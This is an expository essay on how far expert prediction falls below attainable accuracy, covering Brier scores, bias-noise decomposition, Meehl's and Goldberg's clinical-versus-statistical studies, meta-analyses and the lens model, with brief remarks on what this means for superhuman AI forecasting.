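# Expert judgment against statistical models: how far human accuracy falls below what is attainable

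## How far judgment can fall short, and how the shortfall is measured

Many professional decisions depend on a prediction. A judge setting bail predicts whether the defendant will return for trial, a doctor predicts how an illness will progress, and an intelligence analyst predicts whether a government will fall. Psychologists call it clinical judgment when a person in any profession makes the prediction by combining the facts of a case in their head, and mechanical prediction when a fixed rule or formula combines them. Researchers have compared the two on the same cases for decades, and simple formulas have often been more accurate.

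When a formula predicts better than experts, some of the experts' error was avoidable, but the comparison doesn't show how much. When a judge, doctor or analyst predicts wrongly, part of the error comes from the person. The rest arises because the available facts did not determine the outcome, and nobody working from those facts could have avoided it on average. The best accuracy attainable on a task is called the ceiling, and headroom is the gap between the ceiling and the accuracy people reach. Accuracy is easy to measure, but measuring headroom also requires an estimate of the ceiling, which is hard to get.

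### Measures of accuracy

When judgments are ratings or quantities, researchers usually report their correlation with the outcome, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in outcomes that the judgments account for, so an interviewer's ratings that correlate 0.3 with later job performance account for 9 percent of its variation. A high correlation can hide a large constant error, because overestimating every case by the same amount doesn't change the correlation.

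Forecasts of events need a different measure, usually the Brier score. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. Some papers, including *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016), use a version that doubles every figure, so scores run from 0 to 2 and random guessing scores 0.5.

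Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit him as the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. The reason it works is short. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q and states p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecast does not affect the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who believes an event is 70 percent likely has an expected score of 0.21 if they honestly report 70 percent, and 0.25 if they report 90 percent.

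A good Brier score depends on two skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on 30 of them, those forecasts are well calibrated. The usual check, as *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes it, is to sort forecasts into bins and see, for example, how close the frequency of events in the 20 to 40 percent bin was to 30 percent. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster whose stated chance of rain averages 60 percent on wet days and 20 percent on dry ones shows some discrimination.

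In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says 30 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and scores 0.21. A second forecaster says 10 percent on half the days and 50 percent on the other half, and it rains at those rates. She scores 0.17, and the improvement of 0.04 is her discrimination. A third sorts the days as well as she does but exaggerates, saying 0 and 60 percent. His miscalibration adds 0.01 to his score, making it 0.18. Waghmare and Ziegel give the general form, in which a score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. The uncertainty term, 0.21 here, depends only on how often it rains. The second and third forecasters both score below it, so it is not the lowest possible score.

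### Bias, noise and irreducible error

Finding the lowest attainable error requires separating error by source. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, a basic equation he called "completely trivial" and yet extremely important. Bias is the average error of a set of judgments, in one direction. Noise is unwanted scatter among judgments that should be the same. Sentencing is noisy if some judges give a month for a crime, others a year and others seven years. It is biased if sentences for that type of crime are consistently too long, and it can easily be both.

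Kahneman's equation measures the distance from the right answer. A prediction also has to face an outcome that scatters around even the best possible answer, and that adds a third term:

expected squared error = bias² + noise² + irreducible error

The "right value" in a prediction task is the average outcome among all cases that look the same on the available facts. The actual outcome differs from that average because of factors missing from those facts, and the judgment differs from it because of the judge's own error. If these two differences are unrelated, the judgment's expected squared error is the sum of their average squares. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) contains a proof of this and of the corollary that no predictor, human or machine, can have an expected squared error below the irreducible part, which comes from the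 missing factors. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, use the same split and apply it to human expertise as much as to algorithms.

Suppose the right value for a case is 100. Professionals' judgments of it average 110, with a standard deviation of 20, and outcomes vary around the right value with a variance of 1,000. The mean squared error is then 1,500, of which bias contributes 10² = 100, noise 20² = 400, and irreducible error 1,000. Perfect judgment would remove 500, a third of the total. Removing only the noise would lower the total to 1,100, while removing only the bias would lower it to 1,400. Although perfect judgment cuts squared error by a third, it cuts the typical miss, measured as the square root of that error, by only 18 percent, from about 39 to about 32. An advocate and a sceptic can therefore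 describe the same improvement quite differently.

Averaging several people's judgments reduces noise but not the bias they share. Four independent judges would cut the noise term from 400 to 100, but their shared bias of 10 would remain, and no panel of any size would bring the total error below 1,100. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which each evaluator has their own bias but similar training makes those biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging twelve such evaluators reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent ones would, while random scatter falls to 0.29 of a single evaluator's, so the panel looks much more reliable than one person even though its bias is nearly as large.

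The equation applies to each case separately, so the errors have to be squared before they are averaged. If they are averaged first, a judge who is too harsh on burglars and too lenient on fraudsters may appear to have no error over a year, because the two errors cancel out.

The same arithmetic shows why a modest correlation does not prove poor judgment. Suppose the right values in the worked example have a variance of 1,000 across cases. A perfect judge's predictions would then correlate 0.71 with the outcomes, because half the variation in outcomes is irreducible. The professionals' judgments would correlate 0.60, which looks weak compared with 1 but respectable compared with 0.71. Only the gap between 0.60 and 0.71 reflects the professionals' errors.

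For yes-or-no events, *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) derives the matching result that the expected Brier score equals the irreducible uncertainty plus the mean squared distance between the stated probability and the true risk given the facts. If the morning's weather data can only separate days with a 10 percent chance of rain from days with a 50 percent chance, the lowest expected score attainable in the rainy town is 0.17, which the second forecaster achieves.

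### What the ceiling depends on

That "if" carries a lot of weight, because a ceiling always belongs to a stated body of information. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, illustrate the point with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Their example yields these expected Brier scores:

| What the forecaster has to go on | Forecasts | Expected Brier score |
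|---|---|---|
| Nothing about either toss | always 0.25 | 0.19 |
| The result of the first toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0.125 |
| The first toss, plus a false belief that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time | 0 or 0.6 | 0.13 |
| An unrelated toss, mistaken for the first | 0 or 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both tosses | 0 or 1 | 0 |

Someone who knows only the first toss and scores 0.125 cannot do better with that information. If they also see the second toss, they can eliminate the whole 0.125. The forecaster who sees the unrelated toss makes forecasts that vary exactly as much as those of someone who knows the first toss, but the variation has nothing to do with the outcome. He would do better to ignore the toss and say 0.25 every time.

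In real tasks, the accuracy attainable with the information an expert had can be far below what better information would allow. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed families from a long-running American study after hundreds of researchers had tried to predict the children's school grades at age 15 from data collected up to age 9. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. That term he had moved his online schooling from the dining room to the basement, where he often played video games. No survey taken by age 9 could have recorded the move, so better analysis of the survey data would not have helped. Irreducible error, as Lundberg and colleagues use the term, falls only when the task changes, for example through better measurements or a shorter gap between measurement and outcome.

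In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) argue that "irreducible" only means irreducible given present information. Nobody can tell how close a field has come to the final limit, they argue, because nobody knows what data will become collectible or how powerful algorithms will get. This seems right about the final limit, but the ceiling on a fixed set of facts is easier to estimate. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) uses machine learning as a benchmark for the best performance achievable with given features, then measures what share of the predictable variation a theory captures. By that standard, the exaggerating weather forecaster, who gained 0.03 of an available 0.04, captured three quarters of the possible improvement. Similarly, when a formula beats an expert on identical facts, the expert could have been more accurate by at least the difference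 between them, and possibly more.

Headroom also depends on whose accuracy counts as human, so a claim that a machine beats "humans" means little without knowing which humans it beat. The typical practitioner, the best individuals and a team working with statistical tools provide different baselines, and the team may also have facts that a lone expert lacked. Satopää and colleagues analysed forecasts from tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015, on questions such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by a certain date. Thirty days before the outcomes were known, untrained individuals scored 0.19 (lower is better), teams with some training in probability 0.14, and superforecasters 0.08. Superforecasters were the top 2 percent from earlier rounds and also worked in teams, so their score reflects both selection and collaboration.

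The same analysis includes a "maximum achievable" improvement, a term that is easy to misread. It refers to an omniscient forecaster with no bias, no noise and complete information, including about future events, who would score zero. The best attainable score a month before an election or a treaty lies somewhere between zero and the superforecasters' 0.08, but the tournament data do not determine where.

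### Two ways for headroom to be small

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) points out that human accuracy can be close to the attainable limit for two opposite reasons. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe. Or it may be so hard that no one could do it well, however intelligent, as with detailed weather forecasts beyond about ten days, where the errors are large but chaos makes nearly all of them irreducible.

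Even when the ceiling is low, headroom can be large, because people can do worse than a constant guess. Satopää and colleagues estimated that about 19 percent of the tournament questions ended in a change from the status quo. A forecaster who knew that rate and gave 19 percent to every question would have scored about 0.15, well ahead of the untrained individuals who followed the news and thought about each question. Those individuals could have removed part of their headroom by using this rate alone, without any insight into world affairs.

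Luck and skill can also coexist. Sotala reports that Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein, who had long held opposite views of expert intuition, agreed that poker and warfare involve much uncertainty but still reward skill, whereas cues for predicting individual share prices are close to worthless. The room for skill in a domain can change. Weather forecasting was largely guesswork until meteorological theory gave forecasters useful cues.

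People disagree about how far human judgment falls below what is attainable on questions that matter in practice. Some think the gap is large, because formulas beat experts, professionals disagree widely about the same case, and a few trained forecasters clearly beat the rest. Others think that people, at least trained ones with good tools, are already near the ceiling. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have applied that view to geopolitical forecasting, and a reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, treats that view as already falsified or soon to be. A third group thinks the comparisons underrate experts, because the scoring leaves out some of what they know and do. The dispute matters to arguments about superhuman AI because, as Heninger and Johnson observe, people often assume without saying so that there is "ample headroom" above us in virtually every domain. If that assumption is right,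 a more capable system could out-predict, and so out-plan, people in courts, markets and wars. If humans are already close to the ceiling, extra intelligence would help it much less there. Sotala cautions that the existence of limits to prediction does not show that humans are near them.

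## Studies in which simple formulas predict better than experts

Since the 1920s, researchers have looked for avoidable expert error by giving an expert and a formula the same cases and checking which predictions are more accurate. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected the early comparisons in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A later review of his work, *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), credits him with putting the question at the centre of applied psychology.

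Meehl compared ways of combining facts, wherever the facts came from. A formula could use an interviewer's impressions or a psychiatrist's ratings, as long as a fixed rule turned them into a prediction. So the comparison doesn't test whether experts are useful, since they may be needed to supply the ratings.

### Meehl's 1954 review

Meehl had 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly he screened them. All but one predicted success in training or schooling, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. According to the extracts Pollock reproduces in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the formula was about as accurate as the clinicians or more so in every study except one. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, concede that the exception's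 test statistics were inflated and that Meehl should have scored it as a tie.

The studies vary a lot in how convincing they are. In one of the best designed, Sarbin compared two ways of predicting the first-term grades of 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put each student's school rank and aptitude score into an equation fitted on earlier students. The university's counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, saw the same two numbers. They also had an interviewer's notes, personality and interest inventories, further test scores and an eight-page form about the student's life, and they met each student in person. For the 89 women, the counsellors' predictions correlated 0.69 with grades and the equation's 0.70. For the 73 men, the figures were 0.35 and 0.45. Meehl saw no significant difference in 1954, although he and Grove later called the men's result significant.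 With 73 students, a gap of that size could easily be chance, so a tie seems the safer reading. Even with the interviews and extra material, the counsellors were not measurably more accurate than the equation.

The earliest comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his age and type of crime, and counted how many were favourable. Predictions of success on parole from this tally were right 76 percent of the time, while those of two prison psychiatrists were right 85 and 80 percent of the time. The tally's predictions of failure were right 69 percent of the time, against 30 and 51 percent for the psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl treat this as a clear win for the tally, partly because the psychiatrists left many doubtful cases undecided. The result is a little less clear than that, because part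 of the pattern could come from the psychiatrists' caution. Someone who predicts failure freely will be wrong in more of those predictions and right in more of their predictions of success.

Wittman's 1941 study had the widest gap between formula and experts. She devised a 30-item scale to predict how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, and chose its weights by judgment from earlier research. Psychiatric staff made their own predictions at a conference before treatment. Across 343 patients and five grades of outcome, the scale was right about 81 percent of the time and the psychiatrists about 45 percent. Many of the scale's items were impressions of the kind psychiatrists form in their daily work.

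Another study in the book separates gathering facts from combining them even more clearly. Skilled case readers rated specific factors from clients' first interviews, and a crude index of those ratings correlated 0.52 with the clients' later progress in 47 new cases. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another.

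Meehl was more cautious than his reputation suggests. He thought the evidence too thin for a strong general claim and called for research into which situations suit each method. Many psychologists responded to the book with their own comparisons. Grove and Meehl estimate that over the next few decades, about three fifths of studies showed a significant advantage for the formula and two fifths showed an approximate tie. They thought it fair to count the ties for the formula because a formula costs less. That is reasonable for a hospital choosing a method, but cost has no bearing on headroom, which concerns only accuracy.

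### Goldberg's test: psychosis or neurosis

One comparison used a task on which experts had good reason to expect to do better than a formula. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a long questionnaire that yields a profile of scores on separate scales. One of its uses was to tell psychosis, in which a patient loses touch with reality, from neurosis, an older label for conditions dominated by anxiety or obsession. Psychologists traditionally believed that the difference lay in the pattern of the whole profile and that adding up single scales would miss it. Meehl himself expected skilled clinicians to beat a linear formula at this task.

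He collected 861 profiles from seven American hospitals and clinics, each from a patient whom staff had diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Then 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. They saw only the profiles and knew that each patient had been diagnosed as one or the other.

Goldberg (1965), in *Diagnosticians vs. diagnostic signs*, set the judges against a rule that needs only pencil and paper:

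L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt

The rule adds a patient's scores for defensive answering (L), paranoia (Pa) and schizophrenia (Sc), then subtracts the scores for hysteria (Hy) and psychasthenia (Pt), an old term for obsessive anxiety. A high total points to psychosis.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reports the results for all 861 profiles as correlations with the clinics' diagnoses. The right-hand column below converts these correlations into approximate hit rates, assuming that the two groups are equal in size and that scores within each group follow a bell curve.

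| Predictor | Correlation with diagnosis | Approximate share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate judge | 0.14 | 56% |
| Typical judge | 0.28 | 61% |
| Average of all 29 judges' ratings | 0.35 | 65% |
| Most accurate judge | 0.39 | 66% |
| Five-scale rule | 0.44 | 69% |
| Best-fitting weights on all 11 scales | 0.46 | 70% |

Answering "neurotic" every time would have been right 53 percent of the time, because 53 percent of the patients were neurotic. Using the test, the typical psychologist beat that by about 8 percentage points and the rule by about 16. Neither the psychologists nor the rule did well in absolute terms.

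The rule beat the typical judge in six of the seven clinics but the best judge in only four. In the other three, at least one psychologist did better, sometimes by a lot. In one clinic the top judge reached 0.56 and the rule 0.39. But the top judge differed from clinic to clinic. With 29 people judging about a hundred cases, somebody will look excellent by luck, and nobody knew in advance which judge would do best.

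### The meta-analyses

A single task can be unusual, so the argument depends mainly on pooled results. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) lists ten areas with comparative studies, including bankruptcy and parole. Grove and Meehl summarised a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of separate studies) that Grove, Zald and colleagues published in full in 2000 as *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*.

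Grove and colleagues searched for English-language studies since the 1920s that predicted human behaviour or matters of health and reported at least one human and one mechanical prediction. They found 136, with 617 comparisons. The human judges ranged from people with little education to highly trained medical specialists, and the formulas ranged from a single cut-off score to early artificial intelligence. The researchers left out studies in which the two methods predicted for different people, since one set of people might have been easier to predict. They also required that both methods use the same information, or that one use a subset of the other's. The formula never had more information than the expert, and in most studies it had less.

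For each study, Grove and Meehl took the median difference in accuracy and called a winner only if the gap was large enough to matter, roughly the difference between 50 and 60 percent of cases correct, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. On this test the formula won 64 studies, the experts won 8 and 64 were ties. If the methods had been equally good, a split of 64 to 8 in the 72 decisive studies would arise by chance less than once in a billion times. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians excel, but the eight expert wins had nothing obvious in common. Neither years of training nor experience made any real difference to how clinicians compared with the formula.

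Grove and colleagues found that formulas were, on average, about 10 percent more accurate than experts. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and colleagues had to exclude studies that reported only that the methods did not differ significantly, without giving the accuracies, which may have reduced the number of ties.

Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, looked only at mental health practitioners and arrived at a similar figure. Across 67 studies from 56 years of research, statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall, and 13 percent more accurate in the 48 comparisons that met the strictest standards. The advantage varied with what people were predicting, the type of formula, and how much information the practitioners and the formulas each had.

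Formulas seem to do less well in diagnosing physical illness than in other areas. In the few studies that tested a diagnostic rule and doctors' judgment on the same patients, the rule was rarely better. Typically, one method missed fewer cases of disease but raised more false alarms, which suggests that the two differed mainly in their threshold for calling someone ill.

The gap is wider in hiring and admissions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. Each study had to test experts and a formula on the same outcome, with the same information where possible, and the formula could never have more information than the experts. The experts knew the jobs and organisations involved. The last column shows the square of each correlation.

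| Outcome | Formula's correlation | Experts' correlation | Variation accounted for, formula against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 | 19% against 8% |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 | 18% against 13% |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 | 10% against 3% |
| Grade average | 0.58 | 0.48 | 34% against 23% |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 | 22% against 21% |

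The formula's advantage disappears for two of the five outcomes under the strictest correction for weights fitted to a particular sample, though the experts do not outperform the formula on either. The comparison in the last row is also uncertain, because the experts' figure is based on only 161 students.

Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) still describe it as a robust finding that mechanical combination of information matches or outperforms holistic judgment in hiring and education. They note that practitioners seldom use the mechanical method.

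### How large the advantage is

The job-performance result looks large or small depending on the measure. A correlation of 0.44 is 57 percent higher than one of 0.28, and it accounts for about two and a half times as much of the variation between workers. Yet the typical error in estimating a worker's performance would shrink by only about 6 percent, even if an employer made the best possible use of each set of predictions, because neither method accounts for most of the variation. Small gains in prediction can still matter to an employer who makes many choices. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that when an employer hires 30 percent of applicants, combining the data by judgment loses about a quarter of the selection system's improvement in the rate of acceptable hires.

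The average gain across the broader set of studies is smaller, at 10 percent. If that is a relative gain, it would raise an expert's accuracy from 60 correct cases in every 100 to 66, and cut errors from 40 to 34. The improvement is consistent and often takes little effort, but on its own it is far from enough to show that experts are poor predictors. Further argument is needed to conclude from these studies that human accuracy falls very far below what is attainable.

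### Why a formula's score is only a lower bound

That step starts from the fact that a formula's accuracy is not the ceiling. Somebody chose its facts and its weights, often crudely, and a better choice might have predicted better. When a formula beats an expert who has all the same facts, the quantities line up like this:

expert's accuracy < formula's accuracy ≤ ceiling on the formula's facts ≤ ceiling on the expert's facts

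The last step holds because extra information never lowers the best attainable accuracy, since anyone who has it can ignore it. The typical judge in Goldberg's data therefore had headroom of at least 0.16 in correlation, the gap between 0.28 and 0.44.

Goldberg's own rule later turned out to fall short of the ceiling. For decades researchers failed to beat it with more complicated combinations of the MMPI scales. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, succeeded by studying the psychologists who had lost to it. Goldberg had found slight signs that their judgments contained valid information that no linear formula captured. Ganzach traced much of it to the spread, or scatter, among related scales:

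scatter = √[Σ(scale score − mean of the related scales)²]

Two patients can have the same average score on the psychotic scales even though one has moderate scores throughout and the other scores high on mania and low on schizophrenia. The clinics diagnosed psychosis if even one psychotic symptom was strong, so the second patient was more likely to be psychotic. A formula that only adds up scores can't account for this difference.

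Ganzach added two scatter terms, one for the psychotic scales and one for the neurotic scales, to a weighted version of the five-scale rule. When he fitted the formula on 402 other patients and tested it on Meehl's 861, the correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.46. When he fitted it on Meehl's patients and tested it on the others, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.45. These small gains show that a formula can go unbeaten for a generation and still be improved. The psychologists knew part of what the rule was missing, but they still predicted less accurately than it did because they applied their knowledge inconsistently.

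In each of the 64 ties, the experts matched one particular formula, whose accuracy is only a lower bound on what is attainable. Both could be close to the best attainable accuracy or far below it. Many of the formulas were crude, and Grove and Meehl found that simple unweighted sums did not work as well as weighted ones. Better statistics might therefore have turned some ties into wins for the formula, though nobody can tell how many from the studies themselves.

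A formula's low accuracy also does not mean that a better formula exists. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes observes that in typical psychological research the formula's predictions beat the clinician's, but both correlate weakly with the outcome. The hiring formulas left 81 percent of the variation in job performance unexplained, and perhaps no formula could have explained more from what employers knew.

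### Objections to the comparisons

Many of the outcomes used to measure accuracy in these studies were themselves somebody's judgment. Goldberg's judges and rule both tried to match a clinic's diagnosis, and in hiring research the outcome is often a supervisor's rating. Random error in such ratings makes every predictor look less accurate, but it doesn't favor formulas. If anything, it makes their advantage look smaller. Kuncel and colleagues give an example in which the ratings have a reliability of 0.60, meaning that 40 percent of their variation is error. Correcting for that error raises observed correlations of 0.25 and 0.30 to 0.32 and 0.39, which widens the gap. The same correction would raise the job-performance figures from 0.28 and 0.44 to about 0.36 and 0.57.

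Contamination is a more serious problem, because the predictor may have influenced the outcome. In Wittman's study, staff who had made the prognoses probably also helped to judge the results, which would have favoured the psychiatrists. In Goldberg's data, contamination could have favoured either side. Ganzach reports that the clinics had the MMPI results when they diagnosed 469 of the 861 patients and did not have them for 300, and that it is unknown whether they had them for the other 92.

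Goldberg's results by clinic allow a check on the effect of contamination. In the three clinics that diagnosed without the MMPI, the average correlation, weighted by number of patients, is about 0.34 for the rule and 0.18 for the typical judge. In the three where the MMPI was available, the averages are 0.48 and 0.31. Contamination seems to have made both look more accurate than they were, but the gap between them is almost the same in the two groups, 0.16 and 0.17. This comparison can't rule out that the clinics were wrong about some patients, in which case a psychologist who judged those patients more accurately than the clinic did would have been scored as less accurate.

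Other critics doubt that the judges in these studies were really experts. Dawes describes psychologists who see a low correlation for the formula and a lower one for the judges, and conclude that linear modelling is a poor method and that the researchers used the wrong judges. Meehl had himself complained that researchers said too little about their clinicians' skill, and he saw no reason to treat a Bavarian physician, not otherwise described, as a fair sample of clinical judgment. Only five of his studies scored clinicians separately, so he could say little about the best clinicians.

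The available results for individual experts give the critics limited support. Melton had 14 counsellors predict the grades of 543 students after interviewing them. Eleven did worse than a two-variable equation, and three did better, but not significantly. When the less accurate counsellors could consult the equation's predictions, they became as accurate as the good ones. At Harvard in 1936, three members of the dean's office predicted freshman grades, and one of them beat the formula by a margin so small that it could have been luck. Meehl pointed out that researchers must follow a clinician over time before calling them good, because they may otherwise have picked "the momentarily luckiest fellow" among equally mediocre guessers.

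I think this objection keeps some force, because few studies ever selected judges for proven accuracy and then tested them again.

 The comparisons tell us much more about typical practitioners than about the best ones, and typical practitioners make most of the decisions.

The remaining worry is that some researchers in the older studies tested a formula on the same cases they had used to fit its weights, so its measured accuracy partly reflects coincidences in the sample. The risk is greatest with many predictors and few people. One sample in the hiring research had 35 workers and at least six types of predictor, and the formula fitted to it reached a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.35 for the assessors. Kuncel and colleagues excluded formulas whose designers had picked predictors by looking at the results, and adjusted fitted correlations downward.

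Formulas with no fitted weights are a cleaner test because they cannot overfit. In five of the job-performance samples, the formula gave every score equal weight. Its correlations average about 0.33, compared with 0.23 for the experts. This advantage is smaller than the overall gap between 0.44 and 0.28, but it appears in all five samples. Ganzach's version of Goldberg's rule passed a similar test, reaching 0.44 with weights fitted entirely on other patients.

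Some of the evidence is weaker than its weight in the averages implies. The largest hiring comparison took the formula's accuracy from one meta-analysis and the assessors' from another, and it is unclear whether the assessors had the same information. Kuncel and colleagues also acknowledge that unpublished studies could shift their estimates. These flaws make the size of the formulas' advantage uncertain, but they are less likely to explain its direction, because the most common flaw across the 136 studies was giving the expert more information than the formula, which favoured the expert.

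## Why a formula built from an expert's own judgments can beat the expert

An expert who predicts less accurately than a formula may be giving the facts the wrong weights, or may be applying sound weights inconsistently from one case to the next. Psychologists separate the two faults by fitting a second formula that predicts the expert's judgments instead of the outcome. They build it from those judgments without any outcome data, but in most studies it has still predicted the outcome better than the expert did.

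### The lens model

The method comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model. A judge can't observe the outcome in advance and has to work from cues, such as an applicant's test scores, grades and references. The outcome is related to the cues in one way and the judge's predictions in another. A researcher therefore fits two regressions on the same cues:

outcome = weighted sum of the cues + residual

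judgment = weighted sum of the same cues, with the judge's weights + residual

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that links the two sides, which Tucker put in this form in 1964:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between judgments and outcomes.
- Re is the predictability of the outcome, the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the cues.
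- Rs is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum that best reproduces them.
- G is the match of weights, the correlation between the two weighted sums. It equals 1 if the judge weights the cues in the best proportions.
- C is the correlation between the two residuals. It is positive when the judge knows something useful that no weighted sum of these cues contains.

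The equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of judgments. A regression leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with every cue, and so with any weighted sum of the cues. Judgments and outcomes can therefore correlate only through their weighted sums, which gives the first term, or through their residuals, which gives the second. When judgments and outcomes are each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, each term is the correlation between the two sums, or the two residuals, multiplied by both their standard deviations.

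Suppose an admissions officer predicts students' grades, with Re = 0.7, Rs = 0.8, G = 0.9 and C = 0.

| Predictor | Calculation | Correlation with grades |
|---|---|---|
| The officer | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.504 |
| A formula copied from the officer | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 |
| The best linear formula | 0.7 | 0.70 |

The copied formula uses the officer's weights but applies them identically to every applicant, so Rs rises to 1. Inconsistency therefore lowered the officer's accuracy by 0.126, and wrong weights lowered it by another 0.07. The best linear formula still leaves 51 percent of the variation in grades unexplained, and no reweighting of these cues would reduce that. Because the terms multiply, the size of each loss depends a little on which fault is corrected first. Correcting the weights first would gain 0.056 and consistency would then add 0.14, so inconsistency is the larger fault in either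 order.

### When the copy beats the original

Goldberg explained the copy's advantage by noting that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue and distraction lead people to judge the same case differently on different occasions, and random error of this kind can only lower accuracy. A regression over many cases averages most of it away. Unfortunately the regression also discards anything valid in the residual, such as a clinician's eye for a telling combination of symptoms. The copy is more accurate than the judge when

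G·Re·(1−Rs) > C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

The left side is the accuracy the formula gains from consistency, and the right side is the accuracy it loses by leaving out some of the expert's knowledge. The admissions officer would need a C of about 0.29 to be as accurate as the formula based on the officer's judgments.

Goldberg tried this on the 29 psychologists who had tried to tell psychosis from neurosis. He fitted a separate formula to each psychologist's ratings, using the questionnaire's 11 scale scores. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist for 86 percent of them, though usually not by much. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula.

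The components explain why the gain was so small. For the typical psychologist, Re was 0.46, Rs 0.77, G 0.68 and C 0.08. Perfect consistency added about 0.07 to the copies' accuracy, but they lost between 0.04 and 0.05 by leaving out what the psychologists knew beyond the linear formula. The psychologists' weights reduced their accuracy more than their inconsistency did, since the best weights would have raised the copies from 0.31 to 0.46.

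To guard against overfitting, Goldberg also fitted the copies on some profiles and tested them on the rest. When he fitted them on a seventh of the profiles, 79 percent of the copies still beat their psychologists, and 72 percent did when he used only a tenth.

A formula modelled on the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings was slightly less accurate than the average itself, correlating 0.33 with the diagnoses rather than 0.35. Averaging had already raised consistency from 0.77 to 0.89, so the formula had little inconsistency left to remove, and it lost knowledge that the psychologists shared. Averaging many experts' ratings seems to be the better method where a hospital can afford it, but it requires every expert to judge every case.

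Copying also can't repair bad weights. In a study by Einhorn, which *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and then rated the overall severity. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. The features that the same doctors had coded did predict survival once a regression chose the weights. A formula copied from the doctors was no improvement on them, according to the figures that Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, collected. ("Bootstrapping" is the field's name for replacing a judge with a model of the judge; the statistical technique of the same name is unrelated.)

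A study of bank lending seemed to be an exception to the copies' success. Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios. The officers were right 74 percent of the time and their copies 72 percent. Goldberg noticed that several of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, which a linear formula handles badly. After he rescaled them, 72 percent of the copies beat their officers. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80 percent of the firms correctly, and only 9 of the 43 officers did better.

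### Equal and random weights

If a copy succeeds because it captures the expert's policy and applies it reliably, the expert's weights should be better than arbitrary ones. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that even random linear models outperformed real judges. His 1979 paper, *The robust beauty*, describes five comparisons he made with Corrigan. They fixed only the direction of each cue in advance, for example that higher test scores point to higher grades. They then put the cues on a common scale and drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times for each task. The table gives average correlations with the outcome.

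| Task | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Best weights in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
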